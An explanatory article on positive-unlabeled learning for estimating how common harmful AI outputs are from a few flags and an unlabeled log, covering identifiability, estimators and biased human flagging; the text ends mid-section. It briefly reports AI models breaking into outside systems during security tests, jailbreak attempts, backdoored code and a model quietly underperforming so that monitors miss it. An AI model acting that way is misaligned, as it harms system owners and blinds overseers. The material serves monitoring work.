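# Learning to avoid harmful behavior from flagged examples and unlabeled data

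## A few flagged outputs and a large unlabeled pool

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is machine learning from data in which only one of two classes is ever labeled. The learner gets some examples known to belong to that class, called "positive" by convention, and a larger collection of examples that may belong to either, and it must learn to tell the two classes apart. Medical records have this form because they list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient is free of. So do the records of a company that runs an AI system, where some outputs are flagged as harmful and nobody has checked the others. "Positive" therefore means harmful here. The flagged outputs make up the flagged set, and the unchecked outputs make up the unlabeled pool, which contains both safe and harmful outputs.

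Flags come from users who report a reply, paid reviewers who read conversations, and automated monitors that scan far more than people could read. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a monitor that reviewed the actions and internal reasoning in finished sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents and sent suspicious cases to people. Later that year, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers, starting with probes of the model's internal activations, alongside the human response. Harmful outputs that such layers miss enter the unlabeled pool with nothing to mark them as harmful.

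In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were assembling material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million selected by the first stage. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

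The choice of detector matters a good deal for milder harms. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations from five platforms, found toxic model replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations, depending on the detection method. One method would therefore flag at least 2.8% of conversations that another would not. User approval doesn't reliably show that a reply is safe either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that many of the prompts that drew praise came from users trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, who used praise to encourage it to continue.

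A developer could also ask people to mark safe outputs, but confirming that an output is safe can be hard. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of fake online reviews. Several reviews posted at the same moment from one internet address, about businesses in different places, are good evidence of fraud. To confirm that a review is genuine, however, someone would have to trace the writer and verify the visit. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the same difficulty in biology. A biologist asked for proteins that play no part in signaling across cell membranes can only answer "all other proteins". Computer code written by an AI system poses a similar problem, because a single backdoor makes it harmful and a reviewer would have to rule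 out every backdoor before calling it safe.

Formal study of the problem began in the 1990s. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, asked whether a learner can, with high probability, reach a small error from a limited number of examples. Denis showed that a learner with positive examples also needs information about the underlying distribution, which unlabeled examples can supply. In 2002 Liu, Lee and colleagues, in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, considered the classifiers that accept every known positive document. They proved that choosing the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled documents works, given enough data and a perfect classifier among the candidates. Elkan and Noto then added a variable for whether an example has received a label, and used it to derive a correction for classifiers that treat every unlabeled example as negative.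 Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, surveyed what had become a large field and sorted its methods by what they assume about the data and about which positive examples get labels. Most of the vocabulary below comes from their survey.

### Notation and an example

Let x be the features of an output, meaning whatever the learner can observe about it, such as its wording or the actions it contains. Three quantities describe the situation.

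- π, the class prior, is the share of outputs that are harmful.
- c, the label frequency, is the share of harmful outputs that get a flag.
- e(x), the propensity, is the probability that a harmful output with features x gets a flag. Its average over all harmful outputs is c.

We assume that every flag is correct, so safe outputs are never flagged. The flagged share of all outputs is therefore π·c, where π is the share of outputs that are harmful and c is the share of harmful outputs that someone notices and flags.

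The simplest assumption is that every harmful output has the same chance of being flagged, so e(x) = c regardless of the output's features x. This is random flagging, which the literature calls "selected completely at random" (SCAR). Under feature-dependent flagging, the chance varies with x, for example if reviewers spot slurs more readily than bad medical advice. The literature calls this "selected at random" (SAR), a name that is easy to misread.

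A log might contain 100,000 outputs of three types that a learner can tell apart. Type A outputs are overtly harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon. Type B outputs are ambiguous, such as advice on drug doses, which may help a nurse or a poisoner. Type C outputs look ordinary.

| Type | Outputs | Flags | Flagged share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, overt | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| B, ambiguous | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
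| C, ordinary-looking | 94,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% |

Suppose that all the overt outputs are harmful, along with 1,000 of the ambiguous ones and none of the ordinary-looking ones. Then π is 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%, and c is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Their product is 0.4%, the flagged share in the bottom row. Flagging is also random in this case, because 200 of the 1,000 harmful outputs in each of types A and B carry a flag. Only the flagged share comes from the log. The values of π and c come from the supposition, and other values with the same product fit the counts just as well. For example, all of type B could be harmful, with reviewers catching ambiguous harm less often.

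### Counting every unflagged output as safe

A simple shortcut is to label the 400 flagged outputs harmful and the other 99,600 safe, then train an ordinary classifier on them. Bekker and Davis note that practitioners often do this even though the assumption behind it obviously fails. Under the supposition above, it labels 1,600 harmful outputs as safe in the training data.

| Type | Harmful | Harmful but unflagged | Chance of harm | Chance of a flag |
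|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | 100% | 20% |
| B | 1,000 | 800 | 20% | 4% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2% | 0.4% |

A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will learn the last column, but the developer wanted the one before it. Every overt output is harmful, yet four in five are labeled "safe", so the classifier gives these outputs a 20% chance of being harmful. With the usual cut-off at 50%, it marks nothing as harmful and misses all 2,000 harmful outputs. It still classifies 98% of outputs correctly, because 98% are safe, and a developer who scored it against the flags would measure 99.6% accuracy.

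However, in both types A and B, the chance of harm is exactly five times the chance of a flag, and five is 1/c. Elkan and Noto's correction relies on this factor being constant. It is always constant when harmful outputs are flagged at random, but may not be when flagging depends on an output's features.

### Flags inside the pool, or collected apart from it

In the example, people flagged outputs in a single log, which Bekker and Davis call the single-training-set scenario. A developer can also collect the flagged and unlabeled outputs separately. A red team, people whose job is to provoke a system into misbehaving, might collect 400 harmful outputs, while the developer draws 100,000 outputs at random from the log of ordinary use. This is called the case-control scenario, a term from medical statistics.

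A single log and separately collected datasets can look identical on disk but carry different information. With a single log, 400 divided by 100,000 estimates π·c. With separate collection, the same fraction depends on how long the red team worked, and it would double if they stayed another month. Elkan and Noto therefore describe the single log as strictly more informative.

The pools also differ in make-up. A pool drawn separately contains harm at the full rate π. In a single log, taking out the flagged outputs takes out some of the harm, and the harmful share of what remains is

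(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ).

In the example, removing the 400 flagged outputs leaves 1,600 harmful outputs out of 99,600, or about 1.6% instead of 2%. The gap is small because few outputs are flagged. If 40% of outputs were harmful and half of those were flagged, the leftover pool would be only 25% harmful. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that methods designed for separately drawn pools did significantly worse on leftover pools, because their formulas weight the data as if the pool still held its full share of harm. Much of the earlier literature compared methods on leftover pools, so some of its rankings are unfair to methods designed for separately drawn ones. Changing the weights to account for the missing flagged outputs fixes the problem. A developer with a single log can get the same effect by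 leaving copies of the flagged outputs in the pool, which restores it to 100,000 outputs and 2% harm.

### Neighboring problems

In ordinary supervised learning, every training example has a label. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), for example, is a benchmark for detecting harmful Chinese text in which professional annotators labeled 6,000 real items in six categories. A developer who has labels like these for both safe and harmful outputs doesn't need PU methods, except to save labor.

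Semi-supervised learning is closer to the flagging problem because it also combines a few labels with a large unlabeled collection, but its labels cover every class. Liu and colleagues contrast their problem with earlier work by Nigam and others, who trained text classifiers on a small labeled set from each topic plus many unlabeled documents. Adding a few hundred outputs that reviewers had confirmed as safe would turn the flagging problem into a semi-supervised one.

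One-class learning ignores the pool and uses only the 400 flagged outputs. A one-class support vector machine, for example, draws a boundary around them and treats whatever falls inside as harmful. How tightly to draw the boundary is largely guesswork, and Elkan and Noto report that the results are sensitive to settings that nobody has a good way to choose. The pool helps because outputs are probably safe where unlabeled outputs are plentiful and flags are scarce, as in type C. A detector can't learn this from the flagged set alone.

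In learning with noisy labels, every example has a label, but some labels are wrong. Hurried reviewers, for instance, might mark some harmful outputs safe and some safe outputs harmful. The PU problem fits this description if "unflagged" counts as a label of "safe", but then the only errors are harmful outputs labeled safe. Flags are always right, and a share 1 − c of the harmful outputs is wrongly left unflagged. In the example, that share is 80%.

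### Recognizing, ranking and avoiding harm

A developer who wants a filter that blocks any output more likely harmful than not needs actual probabilities of harm, and getting those from flags requires knowing c or, equivalently, π. With c at 20%, the filter blocks type A and lets type B through, including its 1,000 harmful outputs. No filter that distinguishes only the three types can do much better, because blocking type B would block four safe outputs for each harmful one.

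The filter catches 200 of the 400 flagged outputs, which suggests that it catches about half of all harmful outputs, provided the flagged ones are a random sample of them. Bekker and Davis point out that the flags alone are not enough to estimate precision, the share of blocked outputs that are harmful. For that the developer again needs π or some outputs verified as safe. Wang and colleagues criticize many papers on PU learning for quietly tuning their methods on such verified examples, which this developer does not have.

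Ranking outputs for human review requires much less. Reviewers only need the outputs most likely to be harmful at the top of the list, and under random flagging even the naive classifier in the second table ranks them correctly without using c. Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 unflagged outputs. They would read the 800 from type A, all of which are harmful, and 200 from type B, of which about 33 would be harmful. They would find about 833 of the 1,600 missed harmful outputs, compared with about 16 in a random 1,000 from the pool.

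A score is not enough to train a system to stop producing harm, because the system must also learn what to write. A model trained to imitate the 99,600 unflagged outputs would produce harm about 1.6% of the time if it imitated them faithfully. Under the supposition above, dropping types A and B from its training data would remove all of the harm, but it would also remove 4,000 safe answers on ambiguous subjects, including the nurse's. A flag marks one reply about drug doses as harmful, but the model still needs an example of a good reply to the same question.

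## Whether the data reveal how common harm is

To turn flags into probabilities of harm, we need to know c or π, but we can estimate only their product from a log, however much data we collect. This is true even if the flagged outputs are a random sample of the harmful ones, which we assume from here on.

Let h(x) be the distribution of features among harmful outputs, g(x) the distribution among safe ones, and f(x) the distribution in the whole pool, with copies of the flagged outputs left in. Then

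f(x) = π·h(x) + (1 − π)·g(x).

An endless log would give the developer f and h exactly, because the pool is a sample from f and the flagged set is a sample from h. Nobody has a sample from g. To see that this leaves π open, take any amount δ between 0 and π and count that much of the harmful mass as safe:

f(x) = (π − δ)·h(x) + [(1 − π)·g(x) + δ·h(x)].

The bracket is never negative and sums to 1 − π + δ, so dividing it by that total gives a proper distribution, which could be the distribution of safe outputs. The harmful share is now π − δ instead of π, but f and h are unchanged, so π is not identifiable from them. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) gave this argument in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* for the reverse problem, where the labeled examples are the normal ones and π is the share of abnormal ones.

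A single log adds one restriction, which is that π cannot be smaller than the flagged share. This is because the flagged share equals π·c, and c cannot exceed 100%.

In the 100,000-output example, the 400 flags are split evenly between types A and B. If flagging is random, all harmful outputs must be split evenly between them too.

| π | Harmful in A (of 1,000) | Harmful in B (of 5,000) | c |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
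| 0.4% | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 1% | 500 | 500 | 40% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 13% |

The last row is impossible because the log has only 1,000 outputs of type A. Every value from 0.4% to 2% fits the counts. A value of 0.4% would mean that reviewers have already found every harmful output and that the other 800 overt outputs, including weapon instructions, are safe. That is consistent with the counts, although nobody who read those outputs would accept it.

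### The largest share that fits

The upper limit comes from comparing each type's share of the pool with its share of the flags. Type A makes up 1% of the pool and 50% of the flags, so π can be at most 1% / 50% = 2%. Type B allows up to 5% / 50% = 10%, and type C has no flags and sets no limit. The smallest of these ratios is the largest share that fits:

π_max = min f(x)/h(x), over all x where h(x) > 0.

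(With continuous features, the minimum becomes an infimum.) Whether π_max is the true π depends on how pure the purest region is. By Bayes' rule, an output with features x is harmful with probability π·h(x)/f(x), which is highest where f(x)/h(x) is lowest. If s is that highest probability, then

π = s·π_max,

a relation that Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, used to study what happens when no region is pure. If type A is wholly harmful, s is 100% and π is 2%. If only 60% of type A is harmful, π is 1.2%.

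Most methods estimate π_max, so with enough data their estimates are either right or too high. In the 60% case, a developer who accepted 2% would estimate c as 20% when it is really 33%. Every probability of harm calculated from the flags would then be two thirds too high, and all of type A would appear harmful.

π_max also depends on the features. If a learner couldn't distinguish type A from type B, the two would count as one type with 6% of the pool and all of the flags, so π_max would be 6%. Finer distinctions can lower π_max but not raise it, and under random flagging they never push it below the true π. Richer features therefore help, provided flagging is also random with respect to them.

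### Conditions that pin the share down

Bekker and Davis list the usual conditions for identifying π in order of strength. The strongest is that the classes do not overlap, which means every distinguishable type of output is either entirely harmful or entirely safe. The ratio f(x)/h(x) then equals π wherever harm occurs, so π can be found from any flagged region.

Some early estimators need this condition. One of Elkan and Noto's estimates c by averaging the chance of a flag over the flagged outputs. In the example, the flagged outputs are split between a 20% chance and a 4% chance, so the average is 12% and the estimate of π is 0.4% / 12%, or about 3.3%. That would mean more harmful type A outputs than there are type A outputs in the pool. Choosing π so that π·h(x) matches f(x) as closely as possible, as measured by the Pearson divergence, gives the same 3.3%. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk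 Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) warns of this tendency to overestimate π when classes overlap, and describes a correction by du Plessis and colleagues. The correction excludes any π for which π·h(x) exceeds f(x) at some x, as it does for type A when π is 3.3%.

Language-model outputs fail the non-overlap condition if x is the text of a reply, because the same paragraph on drug doses can be harmless when sent to a nurse and harmful when sent to a poisoner.

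A weaker condition requires only an anchor set, a region with some harmful outputs and no safe ones. Type A is an anchor set if all of it is harmful. The flagged share inside an anchor set equals c, here 200 / 1,000, and the overlap in type B no longer matters. This step depends on random flagging, which lets a developer measure the label frequency on weapon instructions and apply it to bad medical advice.

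Sexual content involving children is harmful in almost every context in which a language model might produce it. The harmfulness of most other candidates depends more on context. Weapon instructions may be a reply to a developer's own red team, and a record of an agent breaking into a company's systems may come from a test the company ordered. A region that is 95% harmful would still work well, since π_max would be only about 5% too high in relative terms. But the developer has to know that the region is that pure, and can't learn this from the flags.

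Irreducibility is weaker still. It means that the safe distribution is not a mixture containing the harmful distribution, or equivalently that s is 100%. This can hold without an anchor set, because the chance of harm may approach 100% without reaching it. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the harmful curve is at least as wide as the safe one. Both kinds of output occur at every point on the scale, but nearly all outputs far enough out in one direction are harmful. A score for the severity of threats might behave this way.

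Irreducibility fails when harm depends on something that x leaves out. Zhu and colleagues describe similar cases in marketing, where a few facts about a customer never make a purchase certain, and in physics, where a radioactive source may emit only energies that also occur in the background radiation. If a model's harmful replies were all of the drug-dose kind, harmful in some conversations and useful in others, no region would be almost purely harmful. Without type A, the example would have 1,000 harmful outputs, all in type B, and an estimator of π_max would count all 5,000 ambiguous outputs as harmful.

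Adding the rest of the conversation or the account's history to x may separate the nurse from the poisoner, but it may not, because a careful poisoner writes like a nurse. The developer also can't settle this by testing for irreducibility. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that f and h determine only π_max. Certifying irreducibility would require knowing π or the safe distribution, and the developer knows neither. They add that an anchor set is even harder to confirm from a finite sample, since a region with no safe outputs in the sample may still contain some in the population.

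### Estimating the largest share from samples

A real log contains only samples from f and h, and chance can easily distort the smallest ratio found between two samples. A tiny region might contain one pool output and three flags from a separately collected set, which would suggest almost no harm. Practical methods differ mainly in how they guard against such errors.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) presents a kernel mean method that tries candidate values of π without computing ratios.

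1. Take a candidate π′, subtract that share of the flagged distribution from the pool, and rescale what remains: (f − π′h)/(1 − π′).
2. Represent the remainder as a single point, the average position of its outputs in a high-dimensional space. A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two outputs, defines this space.
3. Find the distance from that point to the nearest one that a genuine distribution could produce. The candidates are weighted averages of the observed outputs, with no negative weights.
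4. Raise π′ until the distance starts to climb.

At a π′ of 1%, subtraction leaves 0.5% of the pool in type A, and the remainder is a genuine distribution. At 3%, it leaves minus 0.5%, which no distribution can match. With unlimited data and a kernel that can separate out some of the harm, the distance would be zero up to π_max and rise afterwards. In finite samples it starts rising earlier, so the method looks for the point where the distance's slope passes a threshold. The method did about as well as competing methods or better on five of six standard datasets. The exception was a dataset of mushrooms.

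AlphaMax, which Jain and colleagues published in 2016, replaces the distance with a likelihood. It first trains a classifier to separate flagged from unlabeled outputs and uses it to reduce each output to one score. For each candidate harmful share π, it then calculates the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting mixture with that share. Shares below π_max fit equally well, for the reason given in the proof above, so the likelihood stays roughly level up to π_max and then falls. AlphaMax returns the share at which the fall begins. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that it came with no guarantee of converging to the true share.

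Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, also start from a classifier trained on flagged against unlabeled outputs, but return to the ratio. They apply the classifier to held-out data and, for every possible cut-off score, divide the share of the pool above it by the share of flagged outputs above it. In the example, a cut-off that admits only type A gives 1% / 50% = 2%, and one that also admits type B gives 6%. Their method, best bin estimation, picks the cut-off where the ratio has the lowest upper confidence limit and returns the ratio there. Using the confidence limit penalizes cut-offs with few outputs above them, where the ratio can be low by chance. Simply taking the smallest ratio would favor those cut-offs and understate harm.

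The estimate converges to π if some cut-off admits a fixed share of the harmful outputs and no safe ones. The admitted outputs form a "pure top bin", which is an anchor set found by the classifier. Unlike some earlier methods, best bin estimation doesn't need the classifier's scores to be accurate probabilities. If safe outputs get into the bin, the estimate is too high by (1 − π) times the share of all safe outputs that fall in the bin, divided by the share of all harmful outputs that do.

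Garg and colleagues tested several methods on pools that were half positive. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Task | (TED)ⁿ | Best bin | AlphaMax | Elkan and Noto | Kernel mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.8 | 1.1 | 7 | 12 | – |
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Photographs, dog or cat | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17 | 22.6 | 33.1 |

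(TED)ⁿ, the combined procedure, estimates π with the best bin, drops that share of the pool as probably positive, retrains the classifier on the rest and repeats. Without the retraining, a large network can memorize the unlabeled positives as negatives, which spoils the top bin. The figures for best bin, AlphaMax and Elkan and Noto are somewhat optimistic because the experimenters used verified labels to decide when to stop training the classifier, which they did not do for (TED)ⁿ. The low errors on film reviews, the only text in the test, are encouraging, but praise and complaint are easier to separate than good and bad advice about drug doses.

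### What the convergence results guarantee

In 2010, Blanchard and colleagues gave an estimator that converges to π_max whatever the two distributions are, and therefore to π under irreducibility. It takes the smallest ratio over an expanding family of classifiers, with corrections for sampling error. They also proved that if the features can take infinitely many values, no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence across all distributions. For any estimator and any sample sizes, some pair of distributions keeps the average error above a fixed constant.

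Their paper also derives a lower confidence limit on the share of the class without labels. Here that class is the harmless outputs, so the result is an upper limit on harm. If flagging is random, a developer can say with 95% confidence that at most some percentage of the pool is harmful, without assuming irreducibility or anything else about the two distributions. In general, no comparable lower limit on harm exists, even under irreducibility, because the purely harmful region might be so small that the samples miss it. The exceptions are when the features take finitely many values and when the data come from a single log, where the developer can count the flagged outputs as harmful.

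Stronger assumptions make it possible to guarantee how fast the error shrinks as data are added. Scott (2015) proved the first such guarantee in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*. With an anchor set, the error of Blanchard and colleagues' estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The estimator was still impractical to compute for data with more than a few features. Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained the same rate with a method that runs on an ordinary computer, provided the kernel can represent a function that cleanly separates part of the harm. Best bin estimation also achieves this rate when the top bin is pure.

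### Why rare harm is the hard case

These rates describe the absolute error. An error of one percentage point hardly matters if half of the pool is harmful, as in Garg and colleagues' tests, but it is half of the true value if π is 2%. If 400 flags are collected separately from a pool of 100,000, half of the flags fall in the top bin, and the estimate is 2%, their confidence limits allow an error of about 1.1 points at 90% confidence. The limits are wide because they cover every cut-off at once. For a single bin chosen in advance, the typical sampling error would be closer to 0.1 points.

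Impurity is a greater worry, because more data does not remove it. Suppose the top bin contains half of the harmful outputs and 1% of the safe ones. If half of the pool is harmful, the estimate is 51%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 2% is harmful, the estimate is nearly 4%, because safe outputs are so numerous that 1% of them fill half the bin. To keep the overestimate below a tenth of π in that case, the bin could contain only about 1 in 1,000 of the safe outputs.

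The kernel mean method's published search is too coarse to distinguish a π of 2% from no harm at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues' search works with 1/(1 − π) and stops once it has narrowed that quantity to within 0.04, but the quantity is 1.02 when π is 2% and 1 when there is no harm. A developer could use smaller steps, but the method calculates its slope by comparing distances at two nearby points, so numerical errors would then have a larger effect.

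This kind of estimation is hopeless for the most serious harms. Anthropic found four serious break-ins in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. If the top bin caught half of such incidents, admitting just one safe transcript in every 240 million would double the estimate. Checking a random sample of outputs doesn't require a pure region, but it also works poorly when harm is this rare.

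### Estimating without irreducibility

If no region is pure, a developer needs other information. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) proposed regrouping, which counts a little of the safe distribution as harmful to create a pure region. This can reduce the bias, but *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) notes that the estimate still does not converge to the true π.

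Zhu and colleagues showed that knowing the chance of harm in a single flagged region is enough to work out how common harm is overall. In the case where 60% of type A is harmful, a specialist who knew this could multiply 60% by type A's ratio of 2% to get an overall rate of 1.2%. Using type B would give the same result, since 12% of it is harmful and its ratio is 10%.

Their practical method works with any existing estimator. The developer randomly discards 40% of type A from the pool, which leaves 600 outputs of type A and 99,600 outputs in all. Type A now makes up 0.602% of the pool but still half of the flags, so the estimator returns 1.205%. Multiplying by the 99.6% of the pool that remains gives 1.2%. If the specialist knew only that at most 80% of type A was harmful, the same steps would give 1.6%, which is too high but closer than 2%. A valid upper limit on the chance of harm never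 makes the bias worse. However, somebody has to supply that limit, and Hirose and colleagues consider the highest chance of harm usually unavailable in practice. A company that can pay specialists to read a few hundred outputs from one region is better able than most to supply one.

Hirose and colleagues replace the purity assumption with one about how features relate to each other. Suppose that the length of a safe reply is unrelated to the hour at which the model wrote it, while harmful replies tend to be long and to come late at night. Long replies will then be slightly more common at night across the whole pool. The developer subtracts a growing share of the flagged distribution from the pool's until the link between length and hour disappears, and that share is the estimate of π. Sometimes two different shares remove the link, and another choice of measurements on the same features may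 show which is right. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if harmful and safe outputs overlap everywhere.

A developer can check this assumption. Hirose and colleagues provide a statistical test for it that needs no sample of safe outputs, whereas they know of no test for irreducibility. But suitable features seem hard to find in text. The subject of a conversation affects its vocabulary, its length and probably the time of day it takes place, so most pairs of features will be related even among safe outputs. A second version of the method requires the features to be independent only among outputs that share further features, such as the subject, and may suit text better.

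Kanamori and colleagues extended the idea to several pools that contain the same kinds of output in different proportions. A developer might have one pool from a coding product and another from a general chatbot, but would have to assume that harmful outputs look alike in both pools, and that safe outputs do too. That assumption is doubtful for such different products. The paper's experiments with real data used measurements of blood cells.

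All of these methods take h from the flagged set. If reviewers flag overt harm more readily than ambiguous harm, the flagged set no longer represents h, and 2% is no longer an upper limit on π. If type A and all of type B were harmful, π would be 6%.

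## Flags that are not a random sample of the harm

Weapon instructions are easier to spot than a dangerous dose in an otherwise sensible medical reply, so reviewers will probably catch more of them. The propensity e(x) then depends on the output's features instead of being the same for every harmful output. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain that this is called "selected at random" (SAR) by analogy with missing data. Statisticians call values "missing at random" when the recorded features account for differences in how often they go missing.

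Let r(x) be the chance that an output with features x is harmful. As long as every flag is correct, the share of such outputs that carry a flag is

e(x)·r(x),

and a log reveals only this product. In the 100,000-output example, reviewers flagged 4% of type B, the ambiguous outputs. Perhaps a fifth of type B is harmful and reviewers caught a fifth of that. Or perhaps all of it is harmful and they caught one output in 25. Each row of the table below would produce exactly the same flags.

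| π | Harmful in A | Harmful in B | Harmful in C | Propensity in A | Propensity in B | Propensity in C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 100% | – |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 6% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 20% | 4% | – |
| 100% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 94,000 | 20% | 4% | 0% |

Under random flagging, π could not exceed 2%. When flagging is not random, every value from 0.4% to 100% fits the data, and the conditions that determined π under random flagging mostly no longer do so. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, proved that neither an anchor set nor irreducibility identifies the propensity if it can be any function of the features. If all of type A is harmful, reviewers still catch 20% of overt harm, but the developer can no longer infer anything about type B from that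 rate.

A minimum propensity would narrow the range considerably. Suppose the developer is confident that reviewers catch at least 10% of every kind of harm. Then r(x) can be at most ten times the flagged share, so type B contains at most 2,000 harmful outputs and π is at most about 3%. Type C could add a few dozen at most, because 30 harmful outputs would probably have produced at least one flag. With a minimum of 4%, the limit on π rises to about 6%. The developer has to get the minimum from outside the log, for example by planting known harmful outputs among those that reviewers read.

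Biased flagging can also spoil the ranking of outputs for review, which doesn't require knowing c when flagging is random. Suppose that only 250 outputs in type A are harmful, because the rest were responses to the developer's own red team, and that reviewers caught 80% of the harmful ones. In type B, 4,000 outputs are harmful and reviewers caught 5%. The flag counts are the same as before, so a classifier trained on them still ranks type A first. Reviewers with time to read 1,000 unflagged outputs would read 800 from type A and 200 from type B, and find about 208 harmful ones. If they read only type B, they would find about 790.

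### How people flag

*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) reports five experiments on flagging with 1,581 participants in the United States. Each participant read 48 mock comments below a news story, 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical, and clicked a flag icon under any that they found offensive and would normally report. The comments attacked one side of a dispute, such as Democrats or Republicans, except in the last experiment, where participants saw attacks on both sides. The experimenters matched the wording for the two sides.

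| Dispute | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Political party | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both sides attacked | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

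Participants were 7% to 22% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side. The paper's summary gives figures of 17% to 63%, but those compare odds, not probabilities.

The bias differed by party. Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of both. A panel with equal numbers from each party would therefore flag about 50% of the abuse of Republicans and 44% of the abuse of Democrats. If a developer measured the label frequency on abuse of Republicans and applied it to abuse of Democrats, the estimate of abuse against Democrats would be about an eighth too low. This error is modest and far smaller than the fivefold difference in propensity between types A and B in the 6% case. The experiments compared abuse of similar severity, so they can't show how flagging differs between obvious and subtle harm.

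These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the participants were doing a paid task with a flag icon under every comment and instructions to use it. Enock and colleagues cite a much lower figure from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Even that figure may be too high for a chatbot. Many people see a social media post, and any of them can report it, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who has no reason to report it if they asked for weapon instructions and received them.

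Interviews help explain why someone flags one harmful post but not another. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something on social media, most of them from marginalized groups. Few had consulted the platform's rules, and most relied on their own sense of right and wrong. One woman thought Twitter should remove a post calling a sexual assault victim a liar, but didn't flag it because she expected the company to treat it as an opinion. Another participant said they had to "pick and choose" because so many flags had led to nothing.

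A company's past decisions can therefore affect its future flags. If it keeps dismissing reports of bad medical advice, users may stop sending them, and the drop in reports could look like an improvement. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that the propensity depends on things most logs don't record, such as a user's earlier experience with reporting.

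### Harm that almost never gets a flag

Most remedies for biased flagging give more weight to flags from types of harm that people tend to miss. This works badly when the propensity, the chance that a harmful output is flagged, is close to zero. Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful outputs of one type, each with a 0.1% chance of being flagged. The chance that none is flagged is 37%, and then there is nothing to weight. If one is flagged, it must represent 1,000 outputs, and a second flag would raise the estimated number of harmful outputs to 2,000. If the propensity is exactly zero, even an endless log contains no flags of that type, so the harm looks the same as a safe type of output.

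A model that quietly did worse work on one type of task could cause this kind of harm. A single transcript may look like an honest failure, and the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares many tasks. Flags for rude replies or leaked passwords would not help find such behavior, however they were weighted.

Some published theory excludes harm that can never be flagged. Gerych and colleagues, for instance, require the propensity to be above zero for every harmful output. Under that assumption, with unlimited data, a type of output with no flags would have to be safe. To draw that conclusion about 94,000 ordinary-looking outputs with no flags, a developer would need some reason to believe that reviewers could recognize harm in such outputs if they saw it.

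### False flags

In the cases so far, every flag has been correct, but people also flag safe outputs. In the experiment on political parties, participants flagged 1.3% of the mildly critical comments, compared with 47.1% of the abusive ones. Even a low error rate can produce many false flags, because safe outputs usually far outnumber harmful ones. If a forum had 49 mildly critical comments for every abusive one, about 57% of its flags would be false at these rates. The share would be lower on most forums, since many comments are not critical at all.

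If w(x) is the chance that a safe output with features x gets a flag, the flagged share becomes

e(x)·r(x) + w(x)·(1 − r(x)).

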